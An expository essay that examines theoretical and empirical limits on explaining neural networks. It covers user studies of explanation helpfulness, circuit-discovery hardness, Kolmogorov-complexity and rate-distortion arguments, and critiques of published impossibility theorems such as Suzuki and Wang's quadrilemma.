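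### Whether explanations help people predict a model

In experiments, brief and correct explanations often fail to help. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people line graphs, each with a highlighted stretch that a simulated AI had supposedly used to choose between two classes, and asked them to predict its choice. The researchers had designed the AI, so they could make the highlighting 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, each participant made 20 predictions without feedback.

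The groups whose highlighting was 70% or 55% correct predicted less accurately than the group whose highlighting was always correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some people did much better than chance. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI was using, so good predictions don't guarantee that a person has understood the mechanism.

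The form of an explanation matters too, and the best form depends on the subject. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small networks to judge wines and mushrooms from six attributes each, then explained the networks to 340 people. Some participants saw a weight for each attribute, some saw a tree of if-then rules, and some saw both. Weights helped more with the wines, where attributes had roughly additive effects, and rules helped more with the mushrooms, where they did not. People did worse with rules they had to remember than with rules they could see. They also found it harder to reverse the network's decision by changing an attribute than to predict the decision.

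A language model's fluent explanation of its answer may make readers overconfident. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no follow-up questions. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations helped most when they gave a criterion that people could apply to the follow-up question.

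Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers can misjudge how the sentences depend on one another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the reasoning that two such models had written for simple maths problems. For each of 50 sentences, participants were asked to choose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. An earlier sentence counted as an influence if deleting it changed what the model wrote in place of the later one. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

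In one problem, about a man named James who runs 60-metre sprints, the sentence in question was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader might expect the sentence to depend on the earlier one that gives the distance. The result is a reason not to treat readable reasoning as a diagram of cause and effect. But the test was about which sentence comes next, so people could understand the arithmetic and still fail it.

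Other researchers have used language models as the readers, with mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers improved other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from the explanations models gave before they were trained to explain themselves. After training, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Models may also be poor substitutes for human readers. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time.

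All these experiments used highlighted inputs, simplified substitute models or the models' own words as explanations, so they didn't test how well people would understand a good account of a network's internal steps.

### Explanation and interpretation

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complex they are. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories by breast density. To explain why it put a scan in a certain category, one could list the values of all the pixels and weights and add the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The network's choice then follows by deduction. On one traditional philosophical account, a sound deduction from general laws and particular facts is an explanation, even if it has millions of premises. Erasmus and colleagues reach the same conclusion for three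 other accounts, which appeal to statistics, causal processes and mechanisms.

Whether an explanation is comprehensible depends on the reader, and a faithful explanation may be too complex for most people to understand. Some researchers therefore distinguish explanation from interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. An interpretation may cover fewer cases. For example, if a network returns the absolute value of a number, "it returns the number unchanged" is exactly right for positive inputs. An interpretation may also replace the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs, or keep the structure of the original explanation but put it in more familiar terms.

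Dowek would not count the list of pixels and weights as an explanation, since it provides no more general insight than a long multiplication. The disagreement is largely about the word "explanation". Yampolskiy already accepts that a copy of the network is accurate, so calling the copy an explanation doesn't refute him. In the terms of Erasmus and colleagues, he claims that some networks have no exact interpretation that people can understand. Their distinction makes the claim clearer but doesn't show whether it is true.

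### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture about what people can understand. The strong version of their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, if the knowledge implicit in it falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". People may take as long as they need and use good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

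Many of a network's concepts may be unfamiliar to people at first. People could learn some of them with effort or a good translation, but others may be what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the network's behaviour and which no human could ever understand. If networks have many important alien concepts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi see no way for the field to succeed.

They give no arguments for the principle, and invite others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They were inspired by the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. They suggest that some minds may similarly be able to understand any other mind in the same class. But a person could simulate a network with pencil and paper without understanding it. The principle is also hard to test until somebody defines the class and says how to measure "most" of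 a network's behaviour.

The field may depend on the principle less than Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest. A complete account of a network would need something like the strong version of the principle. But researchers could show that a bank's network ignores overdrafts even if humans could not understand most of its other workings.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A comprehensible explanation may exist and still be too expensive to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in a multilayer perceptron, a simple layered network. One of their problems, "bounded local sufficient circuit", is as follows:

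Given a multilayer perceptron M, an input x, and a whole number u no larger than the number of neurons in M, the problem is to find a circuit C in M with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or to report that none exists.

Here C(x) is the circuit's output when it runs without the other neurons. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it once, but finding one may require a long search. A network with 100 neurons contains about 17 trillion sets of ten. Trying them all at a million sets a second would take about 200 days.

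Cleverer methods may do better on many networks. But Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The difficulty remains even if the network has few layers or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

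The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit can be very difficult. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one dataset often fail on others.

Some less demanding tasks are easy:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that reproduce the output for one input | NP-complete |
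| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
| Find any set of neurons that reproduces the output for one input, plus one member that it can't do without | Fast method exists |
| Find neurons that respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another | Fast method exists |

The third task is feasible because one can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons present just before the change reproduce the output, and the last one removed is indispensable to that set. In a network with 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 removals. But the set may contain many superfluous neurons. If the first removal changes the output, the circuit is the entire network. Adolfi and colleagues note that a well-known automated method also removes one component at a time, which makes it better suited to this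 easy task than to finding the smallest circuit.

These results are about how much computation it takes to search for a circuit, and a circuit that is hard to find may still exist. The smallest circuit also isn't always the easiest to understand. Ten neurons could interact in ways as baffling as the cells in rule 30, while a thousand neurons are easy to describe if they all compare debt payments with 40% of income.

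The proofs also concern the worst case over all possible networks, including ones that nobody would train. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far is against this. They suggest translating the NP-complete problems into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing software solves reasonably well in practice.

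## What counting and Kolmogorov complexity prove

Premise 3 is that what capable models do has no short description. The simplest mathematical argument for it is that there are fewer short descriptions than things to describe.

### Fewer short files than long ones

There are eight possible three-bit files but only four possible two-bit files. A program that squeezed every three-bit file into two bits would have to turn at least two different files into the same one, and nobody could tell which of them to restore. *Impossibly good compression* uses this argument against software that supposedly shrinks every file. The argument applies to files of any size, although some sellers claim that their programs only fail below a certain size, often 1,024 bits. There are twice as many files of 1,025 bits as of 1,024, so shrinking every 1,025-bit file to 1,024 bits would also make some of them identical.

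A lossless compression method, meaning one that can restore the original exactly, can shorten some files but not all. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, even counting the empty file, so at least one n-bit file doesn't get shorter. Any such method shortens fewer than one in 500 n-bit files by ten or more bits.

Ordinary compression programs still work because the files people keep are not typical of all possible files. Almost every possible file looks random, whereas a letter in English repeats the same few hundred words. The programs give short codes to patterns that are common in real files, and they make random-looking files slightly longer.

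Yampolskiy applies the counting argument to AI. In his view, a useful explanation must be simpler than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so explaining is a kind of lossless compression. An integer can encode any decision together with the data and model behind it, and some integers have no shorter encoding. He infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and simpler than the model.

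The counting argument is correct, but it covers all integers and doesn't show which of them encode trained networks. Training selects networks that do well on data full of patterns, so trained networks may be more compressible than most integers, just as letters are more compressible than most possible files. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether this is true.

Lossless compression of a model is also a stricter requirement than faithfulness. The units in a layer of 1,000 can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing any output. Recording the order used in a particular file takes about 8,500 bits, but an explanation can omit them and still be true of both the model's behaviour and its mechanism.

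Yampolskiy considers an AI that avoids the problem by making only decisions it can explain, but rejects the idea because such an AI would not make the best decisions. This assumes that the best decision sometimes has no short explanation, which the counting argument doesn't establish. When a lender's system chooses between approving and refusing a loan, the number of integers doesn't imply that the better choice is harder to explain.

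### Measuring the complexity of one function

Counting shows that incompressible things exist without identifying any. To apply the idea to a particular network, one needs a measure of how short a description of that network could be. Kolmogorov complexity applies to functions as well as to strings. The complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f:

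K(f) = the smallest length of p, over all programs p such that p(x) = f(x) for every input x

Changing the programming language changes the length by at most a constant. Putting an interpreter in front of a program converts it from one language to another, and the interpreter has the same length whatever f is.

Addition modulo 113, for example, adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. A table of the answers for all 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs takes about 87,000 bits, or about 6.8 bits per answer. The Python expression "(a+b)%113" computes the same answers and has nine characters, or 72 bits. If the table held random numbers from 0 to 112 instead, almost certainly no program much shorter than 87,000 bits could reproduce it.

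The nine characters are an exact, self-contained explanation of the behaviour of any network that has learned this task perfectly, however many weights it has. They don't show how the network computes its answers, since K is the same whether it has memorised the table or does the sum with sines and cosines.

The weights set an upper limit on K(f). Together with a few lines of code that run the network, they form a program for f, so K(f) is at most slightly larger than the size of the weight file. K(f) can be far smaller, as it is for addition modulo 113.

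There is no general method for calculating K. A 72-bit program that computes f shows that K(f) is at most 72 bits. Showing that K(f) is exactly 72 bits also requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of these run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi therefore used standard data compressors to approximate K in their experiments. A compressor can show that a file is simple, but its failure to shrink a file is only weak evidence that the file is complex, because it may have missed a pattern.

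A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin creates a more serious difficulty for premise 3. Suppose someone could prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that a particular network's function has a K of more than a million bits. A programmer could write a program that goes through all proofs, from the shortest up, until it finds one that proves this about some network, and then runs that network on the input. The program needs only the axioms, a proof checker, a loop and code for running networks, which fit easily into a million bits. But it computes the same function as the network it found, so that function's K is less than a million bits and the proof was wrong.

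So, unless the axioms lead to false conclusions, nobody can prove from them that any particular network's function needs more than a million bits. That is only 125 kilobytes, far less than the weights of a large language model take up. Mathematicians can still prove that almost all functions of a given size are complex, and there may be good evidence that a given network's function is one of them.

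### The complexity gap theorem

The complexity gap theorem, which dates from 2025, turns K into a limit on explanations. It treats an explanation as a function g that predicts an output for every input. If g is simpler than f, in the sense that K(g) < K(f), then there is at least one input on which they differ. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose that g and f give the same output for every input.
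2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) ≤ K(g).
3. This contradicts K(g) < K(f), so g and f must differ somewhere.

The published version requires K(g) to be smaller by more than some constant, but the proof works without the constant as long as both complexities are measured in the same programming language.

The theorem is true, and it nearly restates the definition of K. Its lower bound on the length of an exact explanation is K(f), not the size of the weights. The 2025 paper that contains the theorem concludes that nobody can perfectly explain a model with something simpler than "the model itself", which is right only if that phrase means the shortest program that gives the same outputs.

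The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a simpler explanation is wrong. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 perfectly except that it gives 76 instead of 75 for 17 + 58. An exact program has to include this exception, which makes it longer. The nine-character rule is simpler than the network's function and, as the theorem requires, wrong about it somewhere, but only on one of the 12,769 input pairs.

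Capability does not appear in the theorem or its proof, although *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* describes the theorem as establishing a trade-off between explainability and capability. A network that gives useless, random answers has a much higher Kolmogorov complexity than one that adds correctly.

### Complexity on inputs that never occur

The 2025 paper also makes stronger claims about the size of the error. According to one lemma, every explanation simpler than f has an expected error above zero. The expected error is the error averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

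This fails if f is complicated only on inputs that never occur. Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits, and strings that begin with 1 never occur. Let f answer "no" to every string that begins with 0, and let coin tosses fix its answers to the 524,288 others. K(f) is then almost certainly close to 524,288 bits, but the explanation "it always answers no" has an expected error of zero. A bank's network could be like this if it behaved erratically for applicants with negative incomes.

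The proof covers this case, but incorrectly. It replaces f with a simpler function that gives the same answers on all inputs that occur, then derives a contradiction from that function's existence, on the grounds that adding the missing answers would recover f. But the missing answers may account for nearly all of f's complexity.

The lemma does hold for worst-case error, the error on the input the explanation gets most wrong. The distinction matters for premise 2 because an explanation that is exact on realistic inputs can be far shorter than one that is exact on all inputs. Another theorem in the same paper supports this for inputs that have, say, 1,000 numbers each but lie on a 10-dimensional surface, as photographs might if they varied in only ten independent ways. The explanation length sufficient for a given error then grows with an exponent of about 10 instead of 1,000.

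### How many bits a rough explanation needs

The paper also claims that random functions have no good short explanations. If a coin toss decides the yes-or-no answer for each of the 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, then according to the paper it is almost certain that every explanation shorter than 1,014 bits, give or take a constant, gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong.

That can't be right, because an explanation could list the answers to 614 of the inputs and give the more common answer for the other 410. It would be wrong about at most 205 inputs, or 20%, and would need only about 614 bits plus brief instructions. With so few inputs, the unspecified constant might be large enough to cover the difference. But there are over a million 20-bit inputs, and the same method then saves more than 400,000 bits. The saving keeps growing as the inputs get longer, so no fixed constant can cover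 it.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. For N inputs, the chance that a given explanation matches more than three-quarters of the coin tosses is at most about 2^(−0.18N). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of up to k bits, so the chance that at least one of them matches that many is below 2^(k+1−0.18N). This bound is tiny when k is well below 0.18N, but the paper uses values of k close to N, where the bound is far greater than 1 and so rules nothing out.

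Rate-distortion theory gives the correct threshold. This branch of information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, is about how many bits it takes to store data when some errors are acceptable. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives the formula for coin tosses. For a fair coin and an error rate D of at most ½, the minimum number of bits per toss is:

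R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. H(¼) is about 0.811, so allowing a quarter of the answers to be wrong reduces the number of bits needed per input to about 0.189.

This number comes from a counting argument. For any table of N answers, at most 2^(0.811N) tables differ from it in a quarter of the entries or fewer, so one explanation can come that close to at most 2^(0.811N) of the 2^N possible tables. Coming that close to every table therefore takes at least 2^(0.189N) explanations, and some of them must be about 0.189N bits long or longer, because there are too few shorter ones.

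Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov Complexity* that only slightly more explanations than this are enough, if they are well chosen. A short program can search for a suitable collection of tables, so an explanation only needs to give a table's number in that collection. Every table, random or not, therefore has an explanation of little more than 0.189N bits that is wrong at most a quarter of the time.

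Coin-toss examples show how an explanation can be right three-quarters of the time with so little information. Krishnamachari's simplest example is to keep the first toss of every two and guess the other, which uses half a bit per toss and gets 25% of tosses wrong on average. Dividing the tosses into threes and recording only which side came up more often gives the same error rate with a third of a bit per toss. Two of the eight possible patterns, all heads and all tails, then have no errors, and the other six have one each. Schemes that encode longer blocks together can get close to 0.189 bits per toss at the same error rate.

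| Explanation of 1,024 random answers | Approximate length in bits, without instructions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the answers | 1,024 | None |
| 614 answers, then the more common answer for the rest | 615 | At most 20% |
| Every second answer, with guesses for the rest | 512 | About 25% |
| The majority answer in each group of three | 342 | About 25% |
| The best scheme with 25% errors | 200 | 25% |
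| "Always no" | 0 | About 50% |

So the theorem about random functions is true if its limit is lowered from nearly N bits to about 0.19N. With a million inputs, almost every random function still has no explanation shorter than about 190,000 bits that is right on more than three-quarters of them.

### Equal complexity, unequal explanations

A trained network computes one particular function, which nobody chose by tossing coins. Vereshchagin and Vitányi study the trade-off for such individual cases. For a fixed string x, they define:

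r(δ) = the smallest K(y), over all strings y that differ from x in at most a share δ of their places

If the string x lists a model's yes-or-no answers to every input, r(δ) is the length of the shortest explanation that gets at most a fraction δ of these answers wrong. Shannon's theory gives one curve of r against δ for a whole random source, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curves for individual strings can have very many shapes.

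Two models can be equally complex even though a short explanation is much more accurate for one than for the other. For example, one model's table of 1,024 yes-or-no answers might be random in its first half and all "no" in its second, while another model's table is all "no" except for "yes" answers scattered at random over 11% of it. Both tables have a K of about 500 bits. The explanation "always no" is wrong on about 25% of the first table but only 11% of the second. An explanation would need more than 100 additional bits to reduce the errors on the first table to 11%.

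The trade-off can also be abrupt. For some tables with a million entries, a program of about 3,000 bits reproduces the table exactly, but no explanation of 2,500 bits has an error rate much below 47%, which is hardly better than having no explanation. The 2025 paper suggests that longer explanations bring steadily diminishing returns, but its theorem applies only above some unspecified length, and it is trivially true above K(f), where the error is already zero.

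Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, at any given length, the description with the fewest errors also best captures the properties of the original string, in a sense they define. They use this to remove noise, since random noise takes many bits to describe and a short description leaves it out. When de Rooij and Vitányi tried the method on several kinds of data, it removed noise well. For data like these, contrary to premise 4, shortening removes incidental detail first. But the result is about strings, so when the string is a list of a network's outputs, it applies to the network's behaviour and not to its reasoning.

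### Copying and smooth functions

According to another theorem in the 2025 paper, if a model carries h bits of information from its input to its output, every explanation much shorter than h bits must make errors. The proof assumes that a short program's outputs can't contain more information than the program itself. But a network that repeats its input carries all 10,000 bits of a random 10,000-bit input to its output, and the explanation "it repeats its input" is short and has no errors. The information comes from the input, so the explanation doesn't have to contain it.

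The paper also covers L-Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple L of the change in the input. To get a positive result for these functions, the paper divides the input space into small boxes and lists one output for each. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features, but it only sets an upper limit on the length of the explanation, and a particular function may have a much shorter one.

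A companion theorem, meant to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable, is false as stated. It states that if f is L-Lipschitz and has d features, every explanation of up to k bits has a worst-case error of at least a constant times L·2^(−k/d). But a network that gives everyone a score of 0.5 is L-Lipschitz for any L, and "everyone gets 0.5" explains it with no error. The proof uses the fastest rate at which f is allowed to change as if it were the actual rate. Even where the bound holds, the required length grows only in proportion to the number of features. For ten features, L = 1 and an error of 0.05, it is on the order of 43 bits.

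A correct version applies to some smooth functions but not all. Suppose a network scores applicants on ten features, each measured from 0 to 1, and L is 1. Dividing each feature's range into ten parts makes 10 billion boxes, and the score can have either a bump or a dip of 0.05 in the middle of each box. Any explanation whose error is always below 0.05 must specify whether each box has a bump or a dip. This takes 10 billion yes-or-no facts, so most of these networks have no such explanation much shorter than 10 billion bits. But a network whose score is the average of the ten features is just as smooth by this definition, and "the score is the average of the ten features" explains it exactly.

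Explanations of single decisions can be much shorter. If a network's score changes slowly enough, "about 0.7" is accurate for everyone who closely resembles the applicant. The paper claims that larger neighbourhoods need little more, but its proof omits the bits needed to store the different scores within them. Still, an explanation for one neighbourhood never needs to be longer than an equally accurate explanation for everyone.

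### The regulatory impossibility theorem

The 2025 paper applies these results to the law in what it calls a "regulatory impossibility theorem". According to the theorem, regulators cannot pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once.

The proof assumes that people can understand explanations only up to a certain number of bits. An unrestricted model can have any complexity, so K(f) may exceed that limit, and then every explanation short enough to understand must be wrong somewhere. The argument is correct up to this point if one grants the limit, but an explanation that is wrong somewhere could still have negligible error.

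To close the gap, the paper argues that the error grows as K(f) rises further above the human limit. But the theorem it cites gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and that bound doesn't depend on how far K(f) exceeds the human limit. The bound is the smallest possible distance between a right output and a wrong one. If the outputs are "yes" and "no", this means at least one wrong answer. If they can be any real number, a wrong output can be arbitrarily close to the right one, so the bound is zero.

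Suppose, for example, that a bank's network applies the 40% rule to a quadrillion possible applicants, with a million random exceptions. Its K is about 31 million bits, nearly all of them for the exceptions. The 40% rule fits into one line and is wrong about one possible applicant in a billion. Adding more random exceptions would increase K by about 30 bits each, and the error would remain negligible until there were many more of them.

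The proof also wrongly assumes that capability requires complexity. K does not depend on running time, so a program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation has a low K. It would fit into a few pages of code, although no computer could finish running it. Suzuki and Wang also prove that a model of a complex task can be almost optimal while being much simpler than the true relation between inputs and outputs.

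Random functions still prove a weaker theorem, that no regulator could guarantee a short and nearly always correct explanation for every possible model. If comprehensible explanations must be short, it follows that some models have no explanation that is both comprehensible and faithful to all their behaviour, which is the mildest of the three claims about explanation. But the models in the proof are tables of coin tosses, and comprehensible explanations may not have to be short, since the clerk had no trouble using a list with a separate debt limit for each of 10,000 postcodes.

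The theorem has less bearing on existing law than the paper suggests. One of the paper's examples is Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. A bank could meet that requirement without a short description of its model that is correct for every possible applicant.

The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the faulty steps. The paper recommends that regulations set limits on an explanation's complexity and error, with different limits for different purposes. If the shortest explanation within the permitted error is longer than the permitted length, nobody can comply. There is no general method for calculating K, so a regulator may be unable to determine in advance whether this is the case. A company can show that compliance is possible by producing an explanation that meets the standard.

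## Theorems about good models and self-contained explanations

The complexity gap theorem from *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) applies to useless models as much as to good ones, so it can't show that capable models in particular are hard to explain. Two results from 2026 come closer to showing this. Suzuki and Wang take into account how well the model performs, and a paper at the machine learning conference ICML counts everything a reader needs to use an explanation without the model. Both results concern self-contained explanations, which let a reader compute the network's outputs without using the network.

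### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang call their theorem a quadrilemma because an AI and its explanation can't meet four conditions together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour. In the proof, shortness stands in for interpretability. It is easy to meet any three of the conditions, as examples from Suzuki and Wang's slides show:

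| Condition given up | Example |
|---|---|
| Complex environment | The AI's task is to repeat the user's prompt, and the explanation is that it does so |
| Good performance | The AI answers every question with "I am an AI", and the explanation is that it always does so |
| Short explanation | A good chatbot comes with its source code and all its weights |
| Complete faithfulness | LIME approximates a good model with a weighted sum |

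Let x be an input and y the correct output. Many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, so Q(y|x) stands for the probability that the AI responds to x with y.

Perplexity measures performance. An AI's perplexity on a correct output is 1/Q(y|x), so lower is better. If a user asks for the capital of Japan and the AI gives "Tokyo" a probability of ¼, its perplexity is 4. The theorem uses the logarithm of the perplexity, which is 2 bits here and would be zero if the AI gave the right answer a probability of 1.

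An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any requested precision. Suzuki and Wang require the interpreter to compute these probabilities because otherwise someone could number all AI systems and offer each system's number as its explanation. The explanation has |e| characters of at most L bits each, where L is 7 for ASCII (the basic English letters, digits and punctuation) and 32 for Unicode (which covers all the world's scripts).

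The conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x. If the task is to repeat the prompt, C(y|x) is tiny, however long the prompt is. An environment is complex if C(y|x) is large on average.

According to the theorem, the log-perplexity plus the length of the explanation is at least the complexity of the output given the input, up to a logarithmic term and a constant c:

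−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The inequality also holds for averages over all inputs and correct outputs in an environment. If the average complexity is large, either the AI performs poorly, as measured by a large log-perplexity, or its explanation is long.

### Turning an explanation into a program

The proof combines the explanation with a code for the correct output:

1. Give the explanation to the interpreter, which can then compute the probability of every possible output for the input x.
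2. Arrange the possible outputs in a fixed order along a line from 0 to 1, and give each one a segment as long as its probability.
3. Identify the correct output by a binary number that falls within its segment. This takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) digits, because a long segment is easier to hit than a short one.
4. Put the interpreter, the explanation, the number and a short decoder together. The result is a program that prints y when it receives x, so it can't be shorter than C(y|x).

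For example, if an AI answers "yes" with probability ½, "no" with ¼ and "maybe" with ¼, then "yes" occupies the first half of the line and needs one binary digit. The other two answers need two digits each. Suzuki and Wang allow up to four extra digits because the interpreter only approximates the probabilities. The logarithmic term in the inequality accounts for the digits that mark where the explanation ends and the number begins.

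The code is old, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* compares a version of it to Morse code, which also gives common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones.

### How long the explanation has to be

The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than the four conditions suggest. C(y|x) can't be much larger than the length of y, because a program can always contain y and print it. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model chooses each token from a list of 100,000, a 100-token answer takes at most about 1,660 bits. The following bounds ignore the constant and the logarithmic term, and assume that the model is certain of the right output. If it weren't certain, the bounds would be lower.

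| Output | Highest possible complexity | Length the explanation may need, at 7 bits a character |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-digit phone number | 33 bits | 5 characters |
| A 100-token answer | 1,660 bits | 237 characters |
| An image of 512 × 512 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel | 6.3 million bits | 900,000 characters |

Suzuki and Wang point out that people read about 238 words a minute, or roughly 4 billion bits in a year of nonstop reading. At that speed, reading the weights of a fairly small language model, with 7 billion weights at 4 bits each, would take seven years. But this only shows that a copy of the weights is not interpretable. The explanation the theorem requires for a 100-token answer would take 13 seconds to read.

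If an AI always gives the same answer to the same question, an explanation can also meet the bound trivially. The explanation e only has to cover one input, so "the output is" followed by the answer is completely faithful. This explanation is true but useless, like those in Günther and colleagues' example that only repeat the prediction.

People usually want one explanation for all inputs. The theorem covers these global explanations because the program in the proof can read the input. Suzuki and Wang instead argue that it covers them because a global explanation must be at least about as long as any explanation for a single input, which is not always true. For an AI that repeats its input, "it repeats its input" is much shorter than an explanation of a single answer that quotes a million random digits. For global explanations too, the bound is only the average complexity of one answer. If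 answers have at most 100 tokens, the inequality never requires an explanation longer than about 237 characters, even if the model can answer a billion different questions.

Applying the theorem to many questions at once gives a stronger result. Suppose a model has memorised the phone numbers of a million people, and the numbers follow no pattern. For one question, the explanation must have at least five characters. The theorem also applies to a system that receives a list of all million names and returns all the numbers. An explanation of the original model, plus the instruction "do this for every name on the list", also explains this system. The numbers have a complexity of about 33 million bits, so the explanation must have at least 4.7 million characters, or about 1,600 pages.

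A self-contained explanation of a model that stores many facts therefore has to include those facts, unless the interpreter already knows them. Such an explanation is long, but it can still be easy to use, like a phone book or the clerk's list of debt limits. Suzuki and Wang consider only regular long explanations, which, unlike a phone book, always have a short equivalent.

The theorem is less informative about skill than about knowledge. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time, so chess counts as a simple environment, as does finding the shortest proof of a mathematical statement. The theorem therefore does not imply that an explanation of a superhuman chess program must be long. Suzuki and Wang list limits on running time as a topic for future work.

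They also acknowledge that nobody can realistically compute the complexity of an environment like human conversation. They hypothesise that it is high, because programs generated text poorly until large language models arrived. This is decent evidence that no short program can do everything a language model does. It is weaker evidence that the average C(y|x) is large, since a task can be impossible to summarise even when every answer is short, as in the phone number example.

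### Good performance when outputs are unpredictable

Suppose an AI predicts 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The sequence of results almost always has a complexity close to 1,000 bits, so the environment is complex. The best possible AI gives every sequence the same probability, and "each toss has a ½ chance of heads" is a short and completely faithful explanation of it. The theorem still holds, because the AI's log-perplexity is 1,000 bits. So "good performance" in the quadrilemma has to mean a low log-perplexity, not just the lowest any AI could achieve.

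The lowest achievable average is the entropy of the output given the input. A theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) limits how far complexity can exceed entropy. If a program can compute the probabilities in a distribution P, then

entropy of P ≤ average complexity of an outcome ≤ entropy of P + K(P)

up to a constant, where K(P) is the length of the shortest such program. The same reasoning works for outputs given inputs. Since no AI's average log-perplexity can be lower than the entropy, Suzuki and Wang's inequality never requires an explanation much longer than K(P), the shortest description of the environment's own rules. For coin tosses, K(P) is tiny.

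This also weakens the bound for images. The 900,000 characters in the table would apply if only one image were correct. But a vast number of images fit the prompt "a dog on a beach", so even an ideal model gives each of them a tiny probability. Its log-perplexity is therefore very high, and the explanation has to supply less information.

Suzuki and Wang anticipate the objection that log-perplexity might be about as large as complexity, so that the theorem would barely constrain the explanation. They prove that the gap between complexity and entropy can be arbitrarily large. In their example, an environment has one question and one correct answer, a long string that no short program can print. The entropy is zero because the answer never varies, but an explanation of an AI that always gets it right must contain the whole string. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) makes a similar point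 about a source that sends only two messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, although each message can be arbitrarily complex.

The example proves that the gap is sometimes large, but not how large it is for conversation or pictures. An AI that has memorised one random string is also an odd stand-in for a capable system.

Suzuki and Wang prove that K(P) itself, a more obvious measure of the environment's complexity, would not work, because an AI can perform almost perfectly while being far simpler than P. They begin with a simple distribution over all possible strings, then move a tiny amount of probability from one string to another that is extremely complex. Anyone with a full description of the new distribution could use it to find the complex string, so the description must be long. But an AI that ignores the change still performs almost as well as possible.

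### What the interpreter already knows

The constant c is negative, and its size depends on the interpreter. Suzuki and Wang's proof subtracts about three times the length of the interpreter program from the bound. A tighter version of the last step would subtract that length only about once, but the length itself can be large.

Suzuki and Wang note in their slides that a computable function can be a large language model, so the interpreter could be one too. A model with 7 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 28 billion bits. Using this model as the interpreter would lower the bound by 28 billion bits, unless a much shorter program could do the same job. Ordinary answers and images are far less complex than that, so the theorem would not rule anything out.

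An interpreter could even contain copies of ten well-known models. "Model 7" would then be a completely faithful explanation of one of them, but reading it would not help anyone understand that model.

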